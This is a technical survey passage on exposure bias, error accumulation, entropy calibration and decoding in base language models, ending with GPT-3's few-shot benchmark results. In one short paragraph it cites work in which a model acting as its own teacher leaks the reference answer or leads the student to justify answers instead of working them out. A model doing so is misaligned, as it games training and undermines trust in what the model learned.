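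Ross and colleagues show that total error grows linearly with the length of the sequence if the learner makes few errors in the situations it gets itself into, and if an expert who took over after a mistake could recover with limited further error. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to meet the first condition. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner trains again with those answers added to its data. Pretraining has no such expert to supply the right continuation when a base model writes an incoherent paragraph.

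### When length stops mattering, and when it returns

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and training with the log loss can do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that, with high probability, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

8R × log(2M / δ) / N

Here N is the number of training texts, M is the number of candidate models that training chooses from, R is the range of the total score for a text, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The length n doesn't appear in the bound. This version holds for an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation.

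The older analysis starts from the average error per step, which doesn't show how errors are distributed across texts. In texts of 100 tokens, an error rate of 1 per cent could mean one mistake in every text, or one text in a hundred that is wrong throughout. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of texts in which the learner and the expert ever disagree. Until their first disagreement, the two have written the same prefix, so this share is the same whether one follows the learner's text or the expert's. The analysis therefore doesn't have to account for the shift from the expert's prefixes to the learner's.

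The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a language model. One of the candidates must match the expert exactly, so some setting of a base model's parameters would have to reproduce the true distribution of human text. The model must also use the same parameters at every position in the text, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each position, the number of candidates would grow with length, and the result would again depend on length. Finally, the score must apply to the whole text on a fixed scale, because R grows with n if each token can add a point.

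Human writers don't always continue a text in the same way, so the version of the theorem for varying experts is more relevant. Its guarantee still doesn't depend on length when the total score has a fixed range, but the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N. If every token adds to the score, the number of texts needed can grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case even asking the expert for corrections doesn't help.

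In the experiments, networks learned to control a walking figure and to play an Atari game by imitating another network. Their shortfall did not grow when the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In the only language experiment, a small GPT-2 had to learn from another how to close three kinds of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the longer tasks, since the weights of the imitated network also grew. That fits their theory, but longer texts were still harder to imitate in the experiment most like language.

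Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens when no candidate model matches the true distribution. In some cases, one candidate is close to the true distribution at every sequence length n, but next-token training chooses another whose error is larger by a factor proportional to n.

An invented example shows how training can select the model that generates worse text. Suppose documents are 200 tokens long, 1 per cent of them are in an unusual format, and only two models are available. Model A reproduces ordinary documents almost perfectly but has an extra 5 units of log loss per token on the unusual ones. Model B handles both formats but puts 2 per cent of its probability on unsuitable tokens at every step, which adds 0.02 to its log loss per token. Averaged over all documents, A's extra loss is 0.05 per token, so training selects B. But pure sampling from A nearly always produces a sound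 text, while 98 per cent of B's texts contain at least one unsuitable token.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness, including those used in interactive methods like DAgger. The training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method is impractical. For one simple family of models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

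Real networks are probably in this second situation because of limits such as the softmax bottleneck. Foster and colleagues also prove that the error bound still doesn't depend on length if some candidate is close to the truth by a stricter measure, which heavily penalises giving too little probability to texts that do occur. But a worst-case result doesn't show whether, or how fast, errors build up in an actual model, so answering that takes experiments.

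### Two experiments that disagree

Tianxing He and colleagues tested exposure bias by switching prefixes. If a model's own text harms its later predictions, it should write better after a human-written prefix than after a model-written one of the same length. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, started each text with 20 tokens from a real article, and then added either more of the article or text that the model had written. The model then generated 20 more tokens by pure sampling. Readers rated each continuation from 0 to 5, first for quality without seeing the prefix, then for consistency with the prefix.

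| Prefix length | Quality after human prefix | Quality after own prefix | Consistency with human prefix | Consistency with own prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

Using the model's own prefixes lowered quality by about 1 per cent and consistency by about 3 per cent, with no sign that the loss grew with length. Part of the loss in consistency may come from the prefixes, because it is harder to be consistent with a confused text. Automatic scores gave similar results, and extending the prefixes to 80 or 100 tokens made little difference.

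Much worse prefixes did cause harm. Replacing 30 per cent of the tokens in a human prefix with random ones lowered the automatic quality score by about 10 per cent. But the model also recovered. When given a 120-token passage about an air force officer with the words shuffled, it went on to write fairly normal sentences about a wing commander who replaced him in 1942. The longer the model wrote after a shuffled prefix, the smaller the remaining loss in quality became, so r in the earlier calculation was well above zero.

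Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They let the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 openings from Wikitext-103 to a maximum of 512 tokens. In place of the true distribution of human text, they used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same articles, which they call the oracle. The accumulated error up to length l is

R(l) = Σ_t E[log (P_oracle(w | prefix) / P_model(w | prefix))]

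with the prefix written by the model and the next token w drawn from the oracle. They compared this with l × e, where e is the average error per step on human prefixes. Without accumulation the two would be equal. R(l) instead grew faster than length, in a curve that Arora and colleagues call near-quadratic. The table shows how far the accumulated error exceeded l × e, and how many four-token sequences were repeats.

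| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Pure sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

Even the largest of these figures, an excess of 70 per cent, is far below the worst case. It means the error is 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, while the quadratic bound allows up to 512 times at the maximum length.

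Perplexity doesn't reflect the excess. Across lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The first correlation is high almost by definition. Low perplexity on human documents is therefore weak evidence of how well a model continues its own output.

Arora and colleagues argue that error accumulation causes bad text, because the decoding rule changes the excess without changing e. But the rule also changes the text directly, so greedy decoding's loops may cause the unfamiliar prefixes rather than result from them. The excess also doesn't track text quality well. Sampling at temperature 1.2 has the lowest excess, and nucleus sampling has a higher excess than pure sampling, although Holtzman and colleagues found that nucleus sampling brings GPT-2's text closer to human text. After a jumbled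 passage, two versions of GPT-2 may make similar predictions, which would lower the excess without improving the text.

Another weakness is that the oracle was trained on Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 on general web text, so some of the measured error may be a difference in style that grows as GPT-2 drifts away from encyclopedic writing.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. He et al. used pure sampling and measured the quality of the next 20 tokens after at most 100 tokens of the model's own text. Arora et al. added up small differences in probability over much longer texts and found the most accumulation under greedy decoding and beam search. If the excess under pure sampling rises linearly to 39 per cent at 512 tokens, it is about 5 per cent at 60 tokens, which readers could easily miss. Researchers can also look for accumulation in long texts by tracking the entropy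 of a model's predictions.

Distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions, allows a cleaner test because the teacher is exactly what the student is trained to imitate. He and colleagues used their large transformer as the teacher and a 4-layer one as the student. The student's error was only 1 to 3 per cent higher after its own prefixes, and again the difference did not grow with length. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) tested a distilled model for images and text on 1,000 held-out examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. Here, the gap between the model's accumulated error on its own prefixes and on the reference ones widened as the answers got longer.

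### Scheduled sampling

If training on human prefixes is the problem, an obvious remedy is to mix in the model's own words. In scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues choose at random, at every position in training, whether to give the model the true previous word or one it predicted itself. They start with only true words and increase the share of the model's own words as training goes on. The target is always the next word of the human text.

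They tested this on image captions and compared the BLEU scores.

| Previous words in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Always true | 28.8 |
| Increasingly the model's own | 30.6 |
| Increasingly random words | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 |

Scheduled sampling helped and contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Using random words in place of the model's own predictions gave about a fifth of the improvement, so some of the benefit came from training on faulty input in general rather than on the model's particular mistakes.

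However, the fixed targets can teach the model to repeat words. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The next target word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "I took a walk walk".

Huszár (2015) proves in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling's objective is wrong. Even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, the method doesn't lead to the true distribution.

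Suppose there are only two possible texts, "salt pepper" and "bread butter", and they are equally common. When the model's own first word replaces the true one, it is unrelated to the document's second word, which is still the target. After a generated "salt", the target is therefore "pepper" half the time and "butter" half the time. If the first word is always replaced, the model's best strategy is to ignore it and give both continuations a probability of 0.5. If the first word is replaced half the time, the best prediction after "salt" is 0.75 for "pepper" and 0.25 for "butter". A model that learned this perfectly would write "salt butter" or "bread pepper" a quarter of the time.

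A model that ignores its context isn't affected by its earlier mistakes, but it can't write coherent text either. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling worked in practice because training stopped before the model reached the objective's optimum.

Huszár offers another explanation for the original problem. Teacher forcing minimises KL(P_human ‖ P_model), which penalises a model much more for missing something people write than for allowing text that nobody would write. Minimising KL(P_model ‖ P_human) reverses these priorities, so an imperfect model would stick to text that people are likely to write and leave out some of what they write. A perfect model minimises both. But computing the reversed divergence requires the probability that a person would write whatever the model generates, and a collection of documents doesn't provide that.

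### Training on the model's own outputs

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the misplaced targets by scoring whole outputs. Their method, MIXER, starts with ordinary training, then gradually lets the model write more of each sequence itself and rewards it based on the sequence's score on BLEU or a similar metric. A MIXER-trained model with greedy decoding did better on summarisation, translation and captioning than an ordinarily trained model with beam search. But MIXER changes both the prefixes the model trains on and the training objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing exposure bias.

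He et al. found direct evidence that other training methods can remove exposure bias. They tested ScratchGAN, which learns by writing text that a second network tries to tell apart from human text. In most of their measurements, it predicted better after its own prefixes than after human ones. ScratchGAN's developers acknowledge that its text was still worse overall than that of a model trained with teacher forcing. Exposure bias was therefore not the main limit on models like ScratchGAN.

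Current work mostly uses on-policy distillation. The student writes a text, and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each point in it. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which uses the method to restore the reasoning of heavily compressed models, describes this as supplying targets on the prefixes that the student visits. On-policy distillation is close to DAgger, with a stronger model as the expert that pretraining lacks. It also makes Huszár's reversed divergence usable, because the teacher can give a probability to anything the student writes. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes the expected drawback that the student is penalized only slightly for leaving out things the teacher would write.

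A teacher can help only if it can continue sensibly from the student's text. Pipis and colleagues gave a teacher only one looping solution, and it was able to do so. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) builds training data similarly, by cutting off the student's solutions at random points and having the teacher continue them. It also reports that training on longer teacher-written prefixes made exposure bias worse. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that training on fixed expert texts never gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

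*CV-OPD* (2026) cites findings that when the method uses a model as its own teacher and gives the teacher access to the reference solution, the teacher can leak the answer or encourage the student to justify an answer instead of working it out.

*One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports pilot experiments meant to shorten a model's reasoning. Training the model on its own current correct answers left accuracy unchanged at 49 per cent. All four recipes that used text from other sources lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points, regardless of the quality of that text. Outputs from the model's previous training stage also worked less well than its current ones.

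They also tried to reduce repetition in a 27-billion-parameter model converted to write one byte at a time. They sampled 61,600 of its responses and trained it to prefer the clean ones to those that repeated themselves or reached the length limit. The share of bad responses fell from 11.9 to 7.7 per cent, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7 to 80.7 per cent, and the average output became three times as long. Training the model first on a selection of its own short, correct outputs brought accuracy back to 92.7 per cent. A later round reduced bad responses to 0.2 per cent, mostly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning before it answered. The procedure for choosing preferred examples had favoured the shortest ones.

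These results show that training a model on its own outputs can reduce runaway text but, as with unlikelihood training, its success is weak evidence about the cause. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the model's predictions after its own prefixes with its predictions after human-written ones. The same uncertainty applies to assistants, because reinforcement learning gives them practice with their own outputs that a base model never gets, but also rewards them for finishing the task.

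## Why sampled text loses its thread as it grows longer

If errors build up in a base model's own text, its predictions should become less certain as the text goes on. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy per step on text it samples itself equals its log loss on human text. For texts of n tokens:

(1/n) × E_model[−log P(text)] = (1/n) × E_human[−log P(text)]

P is the model's probability on both sides. The left side averages over texts drawn by pure sampling, and the right side over texts that people wrote. A perfect model passes this test because its samples have the same distribution as human text. A bad model can also pass, because if half its samples looped and the other half were gibberish, their average might still match the average for human text.

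GPT-2 Large fails the test. Holtzman and colleagues found that its perplexity was higher on its own samples than on human text. Their figures are averages over whole passages, so they don't show whether the gap grows with length.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured entropy by position. They had four models continue real text by pure sampling, more than 500 times, and recorded the entropy at the 700th token. The table gives the exponential of that entropy, which is comparable to perplexity.

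| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponential of entropy on own text |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Recurrent network, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web text | 23.7 | 61.2 |

By the 700th token of text sampled from GPT-2, the model's next-token predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 61 equally likely tokens, compared with about 24 on human text.

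### How a tiny error can ruin long texts

Braverman and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between entropy and log loss. Let ε be the model's excess log loss per token compared with a perfect model, and M the size of the vocabulary. The gap is then at most

√(2ε(n + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε) / n)

The limit grows roughly with the square root of the length. Strictly, it applies after mixing a little uniformly random text into the model's distribution, so that no text has a vanishingly small probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000, texts of 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, the limit is 48, but the entropy of a single token cannot exceed log M, which is 10.8, so the theorem allows any amount of drift for realistic models.

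A simple example shows why the guarantee can't be much better. Suppose a model is perfect except that at each step it has a 1/n chance of switching permanently to random words. It gets through n steps without switching about 37 per cent of the time, so it gives any human text of that length at least 0.37 times the probability that a perfect model would. This adds at most about 1 to the log loss of the whole text. For 1,000 tokens, that is 0.001 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 only to 20.02, even though 63 per cent of the model's samples end in random words.

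### Derailment by rare tokens

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) suggest why real models might behave like this. If a token appeared only once in training, the model has had little chance to learn what follows it, so its predictions get worse after it samples that token.

They study a deliberately simple version of this idea:

1. The model reads m training tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. It stores how often each token occurred.
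2. It writes by sampling tokens in proportion to these counts.
3. Once it has written a token that occurred only once in training, it draws all later tokens from a "derailed" distribution, whose entropy is higher by a constant C.

If q is the chance of drawing a once-seen token at each step, and H₀ is the normal entropy, the expected entropy at step t is

H_t = H₀ + C × (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ) ≈ H₀ + C × q × t

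The approximation holds while q × t is small. In that range, entropy rises linearly, so the total excess over the text grows with the square of its length, as in the worst case for imitation learning.

More training text reduces q, but how quickly depends on α:

q is proportional to m^(1/α − 1)

With α = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much text makes derailment ten times rarer. With α close to 1, as is typical of human prose, the exponent is close to zero, because extra text makes the old rare tokens familiar but adds almost as many new ones.

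Real models have a fixed vocabulary, and each token usually appears many times in their training data. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest that the same reasoning applies to rare concepts. Their experiments measure how entropy changes, but don't test whether things that appear only once in training make a text lose coherence.

### Nineteen base models

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. For each sample, the model received 128 tokens of human text, plus the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers collected 5,000 samples for each model and dataset.

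On human text, log loss stayed level or fell slightly at later positions, while on the models' own text, entropy rose with length. For prose, entropy rose at a similar rate in large and small models, but for code it rose more slowly in the larger ones.

The researchers then fitted a power law in which calibration error is proportional to N^b, where N is the number of parameters in the language model. Under the derailment model, b should equal 1/α − 1 if training data grow in proportion to model size.

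| Text | α | Predicted b | Fitted b, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted b, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.10, error falls very slowly as the model grows. Making a model k times larger multiplies its error by k^−0.10, so a tenfold increase in size removes only 21 per cent of the error. Cutting the error to a tenth would require a ten-billion-fold increase (k = 10¹⁰) in both the model and its training data. With an exponent of −0.35, the best figure for code, a 720-fold increase would be enough.

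Direct measurements show that larger models drift almost as much as smaller ones on prose. The derailment explanation has weaker support. It correctly predicts that code should improve faster than prose, but this is only one contrast, and Cao and colleagues say that more datasets are needed. The prediction of 0.089 for Wikipedia also uses the formula outside its valid range. The formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, and with α below 1 the probabilities of infinitely many tokens can't add up to one.

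The theory also concerns the amount of training text, whereas the experiment compared models of different sizes. All the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, so their flat results are little evidence of what more data would do. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families improve faster because their developers ended pretraining with better and less diverse text.

Finally, in the theory a derailed text never recovers, whereas He and colleagues had seen a model recover from a shuffled prefix. Recovery would make the share of derailed texts level off, but the measured entropy keeps rising, which suggests that recovery is slow or incomplete, at least in some texts.

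### What high and low entropy look like

Cao and colleagues sorted passages from Qwen2.5-14B into groups by entropy and printed random examples. The low-entropy passages include a long list of tropical storms and what looks like a memorised article about an episode of *The Office*. The high-entropy ones range from word salad about lemons and magazines to strings of broken computer code. Passages at both extremes also scored lower in an automatic comparison with human text.

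They describe the passages in the middle as high quality, but one of them gives the debut of a game show as August 13 and then mentions a showcase "the following evening on August 19". That passage's entropy was 2.57, which is unremarkable. Text can therefore lose its thread while each word remains about as predictable as in ordinary writing. Rising entropy is good evidence that text is breaking down, but milder rambling, in which the sentences are fluent but don't develop a point, can occur without it.

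### Lowering entropy at the cost of log loss

Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, but the model then gives too little probability to the less obvious words that people use. If the original probabilities in the earlier example of the late train are exactly right, entropy and log loss are both 1.14. At a temperature of 0.5, entropy falls to 0.81 while log loss rises to 1.28.

Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real models at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. The temperature at which entropy matched or nearly matched the original log loss was similar for large and small models, which may explain why people use similar decoding settings for both. Truncation involves a similar trade-off.

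Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss. In the Qwen2.5 family, both changes were greater in larger models, and the largest ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception in that tuning seemed to make its calibration worse. Cao and colleagues suspect the cause was a fault in how the software split its text into tokens.

### Why the cost is avoidable in principle

Braverman and colleagues had already proved that a model can be calibrated without raising its log loss. Their method applies temperature to whole texts, raising each text's probability to the power 1 + a and rescaling:

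P_a(text) = P(text)^(1 + a) / Z_a

Z_a is the sum of the numerators over all possible texts. One chooses a to minimise log loss on human text. Since a = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the best a can't make the loss worse. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives

E_human[log P(text)] = E_{P_a}[log P(text)]

Human texts and the adjusted model's own texts are then equally probable on average under the original model, so the adjusted model's entropy equals its log loss. The obstacle is Z_a, which can't be computed in practice because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts.

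Cao and colleagues replace this sum with a prediction of how uncertain the rest of the text will be. Let F(v) be the total entropy of everything that would follow if the model chose token v next. The new probability of v is proportional to

P(v)^(1 + a) × exp(−a × F(v))

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.02. One is an unusual but sensible word, after which the rest of the text would have an entropy of 250. The other would derail the text, and the rest would have an entropy of 300. With a = 0.05, the method makes the derailing token about 12 times less likely than the sensible one. Ordinary temperature and truncation can't separate the two because they use only the tokens' current probabilities.

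The proof assumes that some learning algorithm can predict F accurately from examples. Under that assumption, the calibration error can be made small without raising the log loss, and the amount of computation grows only polynomially. But the procedure requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. With 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is 50 million predictors, each trained on repeated samples from the model. The result shows that text can be stable without losing variety, but the procedure isn't usable for decoding.

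Braverman and colleagues tested a version that takes less computation and looks only one token ahead. On a recurrent network, it lowered the exponential of entropy in long samples by almost 20.

### Surprise, temperature and the two kinds of failure

How a model's entropy changes as it generates text depends on the temperature. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web text at several temperatures. As the text went on, the model's entropy fell at low temperatures, rose at a high one, and stayed roughly flat at temperature 1.

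They explain this by how the model responds to surprising tokens. In 50 web passages, they added a single next token, which could be anything from the model's top choice to an unlikely one, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. Let H be the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S = −log P(token) its surprise. The results roughly followed

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

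Here a is positive, and β is close to zero for the base model. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the next prediction less certain, and an unsurprising token makes it more certain.

At temperature 1, these effects should cancel out, because the average surprise of a token drawn from a distribution equals the distribution's entropy. Other temperatures break this equality. The table shows this for the train example, using the unaltered probabilities to measure surprise.

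| Temperature | Average surprise | Compared with the entropy of 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 20% lower |
| 1 | 1.14 | equal |
| 2 | 1.37 | 20% higher |

If a were 0.1, a hypothetical value, entropy would fall by 2 per cent per step at a temperature of 0.5. After 100 such steps, 13 per cent of it would remain.

Loops at low temperature and wandering at high temperature both arise because each sampled token affects the ones that follow. At low temperature, predictable tokens make the next-token distribution more peaked, so the text becomes even more predictable. Once the model repeats a phrase, it also becomes more likely to repeat it again. At high temperature, each odd token makes further odd tokens more likely, and the text moves away from its subject.

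For *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 13 models continue English and Czech texts. At temperature 1, long outputs tended to drift in topic, style or even language. At temperature 0, some got stuck repeating a sentence or paragraph. OpenAI's base model davinci-002 looped in both languages at temperature 0, and at temperature 1 its Czech often resembled nonsense poetry. The paper gives no counts of these failures, and most of the models were instruction-tuned.

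A perfect model should also take into account how predictable the text has been. If every word so far has been easy to predict, the document is probably boilerplate, and the next word should be easy to predict too. Low-temperature sampling favors predictable words, so the decoding rule could make even a perfect model more and more certain. At temperature 1, a perfect model's entropy would follow the log loss of human text, which is nearly constant, so a steady rise in entropy must come from errors in the actual model.

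### Does entropy rise at temperature 1?

Cao and colleagues found that it does, but G. and Lindsey found a roughly flat line for a very similar model. The number of samples could explain the difference. G. and Lindsey used only 20 continuations per temperature, while Cao and colleagues used 5,000 per setting.

Suppose 5 per cent of texts derail, and derailing raises a text's entropy by 5. The average over all texts then rises by 0.25. In a sample of 20 texts, the typical chance error from derailment alone is about as large, and 36 per cent of such samples would contain no derailed text. The rule relating surprise to entropy doesn't exclude a rise either, because it is a straight line fitted to a limited set of added tokens, and a very rare token might raise entropy more than the line predicts.

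Two other studies found that entropy falls at temperature 1, but both used truncation. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and found that entropy usually declined over a text, including in the base version of Llama-3-70B. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, used top-k sampling with k = 100. In 11 of their 12 combinations of base model and task, longer outputs had lower entropy per token.

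Truncation should have this effect, since it removes the most surprising tokens. In the train example, removing "king" lowers the average surprise from 1.14 to 1.04. Truncation also removes most of the rare tokens that, in Cao and colleagues' account, would derail a text. The measurements are therefore consistent with each other if entropy rises under pure sampling and even mild truncation reverses the trend.

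The comparison is indirect, because the studies also used different prompts and tasks. Cheng and colleagues let outputs run for up to 4,000 tokens and, at each position, averaged over those that had not yet ended. Looping texts rarely end, so they may make up more of the average at later positions and pull it down. The larger study is the best evidence on pure sampling, while the two studies with truncation are closer to how people usually run base models.

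### Choosing a topic in advance

A text might also wander because the model never settled on a topic. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B at temperature 1. For every request, the tuned model named fewer different topics than the base model and chose its most common one more often.

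They then started the answer themselves with a few words on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is". The tuned model's predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain when these words followed the open request than when they followed a request to describe haggis. This suggests the model had already settled on another food. The base model's predictions were more certain after the open request, perhaps because the added words narrowed a choice that was still open.

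Another experiment suggests where the tuned model stores its choice. Researchers asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They could change its reply by replacing the internal data it had stored while reading the user's request with data from a request for a different topic.

People asked to think of a food would name many different ones, as would a perfect model of their answers, so the base model's variety isn't a fault in itself. A model also doesn't need to choose a food before it starts writing, because once "haggis" is in the context, every later prediction can depend on it. Not choosing early matters more for things the text hasn't yet stated, such as the conclusion of an argument. In Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, for example, the model never settles on an object. G. and Lindsey compared topics between answers, but didn't measure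 whether each of the base model's answers stayed on the topic it began with.

For tuned models in a chat format, β is strongly negative, so entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. The median entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 per token on its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 on web text. With so little uncertainty at most steps, the model rarely samples a token that would lead the answer off-task.

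## How far examples in the prompt replaced fine-tuning for GPT-3

Instruction tuning keeps a model on task by changing its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether text in the prompt could have much of the same effect. They introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and compared it with systems that other researchers had fine-tuned, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of a single task.

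Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, and a one-shot prompt added one solved example. A few-shot prompt contained as many examples as would fit in the 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. They compared GPT-3 with smaller fine-tuned models but did not fine-tune GPT-3, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning would have improved it.

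### How a few-shot prompt works

The prompt below uses labels from a grammar test in the GPT-3 paper, with invented sentences.

```
Correct the grammar of each sentence.

Poor English input: She don't like tea.
Good English output: She doesn't like tea.

Poor English input: The keys was on the table.
Good English output: The keys were on the table.

Poor English input: He have two brother.
Good English output:
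```

The prompt has an instruction, two solved examples and a new input without an output. The user also sets a line break as the stop string, so the software cuts off the text when the model writes one.

The solved pairs identify the task, as in the earlier example about Australia's capital. The final label sets the format, because only a corrected sentence fits after it. A line break followed each earlier output, so the model will probably write one after the third output too. The software stops the model there, since it would otherwise go on to invent a fourth faulty sentence.

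With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 repeats itself and loses the thread less often because a one-line answer leaves little room for either. The examples don't make it any better at writing long texts.

Examples in the prompt don't ensure that the content is correct. In the GPT-3 paper's grammar-correction test, the model kept to the format throughout, but when it corrected a sentence about renting a house cheaply, it left out the word "cheap".

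Examples in the prompt also helped GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates to a base model that the next word is the last, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones before the one to be answered. Accuracy rose from 76.2 per cent with no examples to 86.4 per cent with several, but a single example lowered it to 72.5 per cent. For the smallest model in the study, with 125 million parameters, accuracy fell by almost 20 points even with several examples. Recognising the pattern evidently takes more than one example and a capable enough model.

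The second test was news writing. GPT-3 often treated the first sentence of an article as a tweet and wrote replies to it. It reliably wrote a short article when the prompt contained three earlier articles followed by a new title and subtitle.

In many of the benchmark tests, GPT-3 wrote no text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers computed the probability of each option and took the most probable, so the model could not ramble. For free-form answers, they used beam search with a width of 4. The scores are therefore much better evidence of how well GPT-3 handled tasks with short, well-defined answers than of how it behaved in open-ended writing.

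### GPT-3 against fine-tuned systems

The table compares GPT-3 with the best fine-tuned systems that Brown and colleagues list. All scores are out of 100, but the measure differs between rows. The translation scores are BLEU.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
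| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

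GPT-3's clearest success was on TriviaQA. The fine-tuned system that scored 68.0 could look up articles, while GPT-3 could not. The best fine-tuned system without access to articles scored 60.5. The French-to-English result is less certain, because Brown and colleagues suspected that there were stronger translation systems than the one they had found.

Examples helped most on WebQuestions, where they nearly tripled the score. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. On RACE-h, examples added only about one point. We would expect such a small gain if examples mainly show what sort of answer is wanted, because a multiple-choice reading exam already makes that clear.

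GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two sentences. It scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in both, and rephrasing the prompt didn't help. The test is part of SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks on which GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

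### Long texts from the same model

For longer text, Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to tell generated news articles from real ones. Readers were right 52 per cent of the time for GPT-3's articles, both at about 200 words and at about 500, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For articles of about 200 words from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86 per cent of the time. So when examples in the prompt set the genre, a base model could write a page that passed for journalism. The readers judged only whether a person or a model had written each article, not whether it was true or did what somebody had asked for.

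The same paper reports that GPT-3's longer samples "sometimes repeat themselves semantically at the document level", lose coherence over long enough passages, contradict themselves and contain occasional non sequiturs. The article readers found easiest to identify as machine-written, about an actor's promise to wear the same tuxedo all season, has a television host repeat "you can change your mind" three times in a row.

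Examples were also less effective at getting GPT-3 to stop after a long text than after a short one. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write poems in the style of Wallace Stevens from a prompt containing poems by two other writers. The examples got it to write poems but not to stop at the end of one, so the researchers cut off each output where GPT-3 began a new title and author or broke into prose commentary.

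### Order, balance and common words

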